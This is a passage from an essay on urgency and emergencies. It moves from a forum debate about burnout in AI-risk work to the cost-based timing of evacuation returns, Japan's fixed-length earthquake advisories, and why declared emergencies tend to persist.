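The commenter Buck objected that a fair amount of burnout might be worth accepting, because some people are useful to a project only if they can work 60 hours a week, and their work may be worth more now than later, when many others will have joined. Suppose someone works 60 hours a week for eighteen months and then gives up for good. A colleague working 35 hours a week needs about two years and seven months to catch up, so the first person gets more done if the danger arrives sooner than that. Salamon replied that she did not expect the danger within two years, and it did not arrive in that time. She added that people become more productive with experience, and that confusing work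 needs people who notice when a project has stopped making sense.

Other commenters questioned how much a normal life contributes. Ben Pace pointed out that people spend much of it on things like watching videos, which build no lasting abilities. The commenter steven0461 asked why an hour of Egyptology or motorcycle repair should help more than an hour spent thinking about AI risk. This objection is harder to answer, because not knowing the remedy is also a reason to look for it. Rob Bensinger liked the essay but thought many people needed nearly the opposite advice, to ask more of themselves. He also disliked treating AI and daily life as separate, since parents who want their children to grow up have an ordinary reason to care about both.

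Salamon cut a passage about false emergencies from the essay and posted it in the comments. She suspected that claims of emergency spread partly because they include calls to pass them on, and that people in a hurry examine them less carefully. She acknowledged that this does not make any particular claim false. She suggested treating a call for urgent action somewhat like a request for money.

### When to go home

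Ending an evacuation is a separate decision from starting one. *Decision-making on Population Return At the End of an Eruption* (Woo, 2015) proposes making that decision anew each day. Another day away costs another day's lodging and lost work but spares the evacuees a day's risk. Under this rule, they should return when the cost of staying away that day is greater than the expected loss from being at home.

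Suppose the town spends half of its 60 million dollars on moving people and the other half on keeping them away, at 1 million a day. The residents should go home once the chance of an eruption on a given day falls below 1 million divided by 12 billion, or 1 in 12,000. Over thirty days that adds up to about 0.25 per cent, half the threshold for leaving. If the monthly risk is 0.4 per cent, people who are still at home should stay there and people who have left should stay away. The advice differs because the town has already spent the money to move the evacuees.

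Returning too early may also lead to a second evacuation. If there is a one in ten chance that the town would have to evacuate again, at a cost of 30 million dollars, going home adds an expected cost of 3 million. It could be worth waiting up to three more days for readings that would settle whether a second evacuation would be needed.

The threshold for going home can also be higher than the threshold for leaving, because the daily cost of staying away can rise as farmers lose animals and then a harvest, and families run out of savings. If that cost rises to 3 million dollars, people should return at a daily risk of 1 in 4,000, or about 0.75 per cent a month. They need not all return together. At the original daily cost, people who live outside the valley can go home when the daily risk falls below 1 in 6,000, but those who live in the valley should wait until it is below 1 in 36,000.

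Woo's comparison requires a new risk estimate every day, which he would base on monitoring data and the volcano's history. Japan avoids this by fixing the length of an advisory in advance. The call for special precautions in August 2024 ended at 17:00 on the seventh day. According to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *Governor's Comments on Lifting the Special Caution*, it ended because observers had seen nothing unusual and the danger falls with time. After the higher alert, officials step down to the lower level for a second week.

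A rough calculation for the north-eastern advisory suggests that the risk is still raised when the fixed week ends. Suppose the extra risk is inversely proportional to the time since the first earthquake, as the number of aftershocks roughly is, and start counting after one hour. About 60 per cent of the week's extra risk then falls on the first day, but on the eighth day the risk is still between two and three times its usual level. Kiyoshi Takeda of the Meteorological Agency warned in December 2025 that some great earthquakes had come more than a week after the first (The Japan News, *Japan Lifts Subsequent Quake Advisory in Northern Japan*, 2025). The Cabinet Office chose a week to balance safety against ordinary life.

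### Why emergencies outlast their reasons

An official who sends people home a day early may be blamed for thousands of deaths, while an extra day away costs 50 dollars per resident in the invented town, and nobody can prove that the day was unnecessary. He therefore has a reason to wait well past the point where the risk of returning no longer outweighs the cost of staying away. On Guadeloupe, people stayed away for months because of an expected eruption that never came.

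The end of a danger is also harder to notice than its beginning. An earthquake swarm starts on a particular day, but one quiet day doesn't show that the volcano has calmed down. During an epidemic, low case numbers may be the result of the restrictions. Officials can ease one restriction at a time and watch the effect, as long as they wait between steps for longer than new infections take to be noticed.

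Some emergencies also give people powers or budgets they want to keep. In 1973 a US Senate committee found that the country had been in a declared state of emergency since 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one in November 1979, after Iranians took American diplomats hostage. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents were still renewing the emergency in 2025, citing poor relations with Iran and unsettled claims.

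An expiry date does little if the person who holds the powers can extend them alone. It is more useful if an extension requires someone else's agreement or new evidence. After the week ended, Japanese officials could issue another advisory only if another earthquake or unusual movement of the plates met the published criteria.
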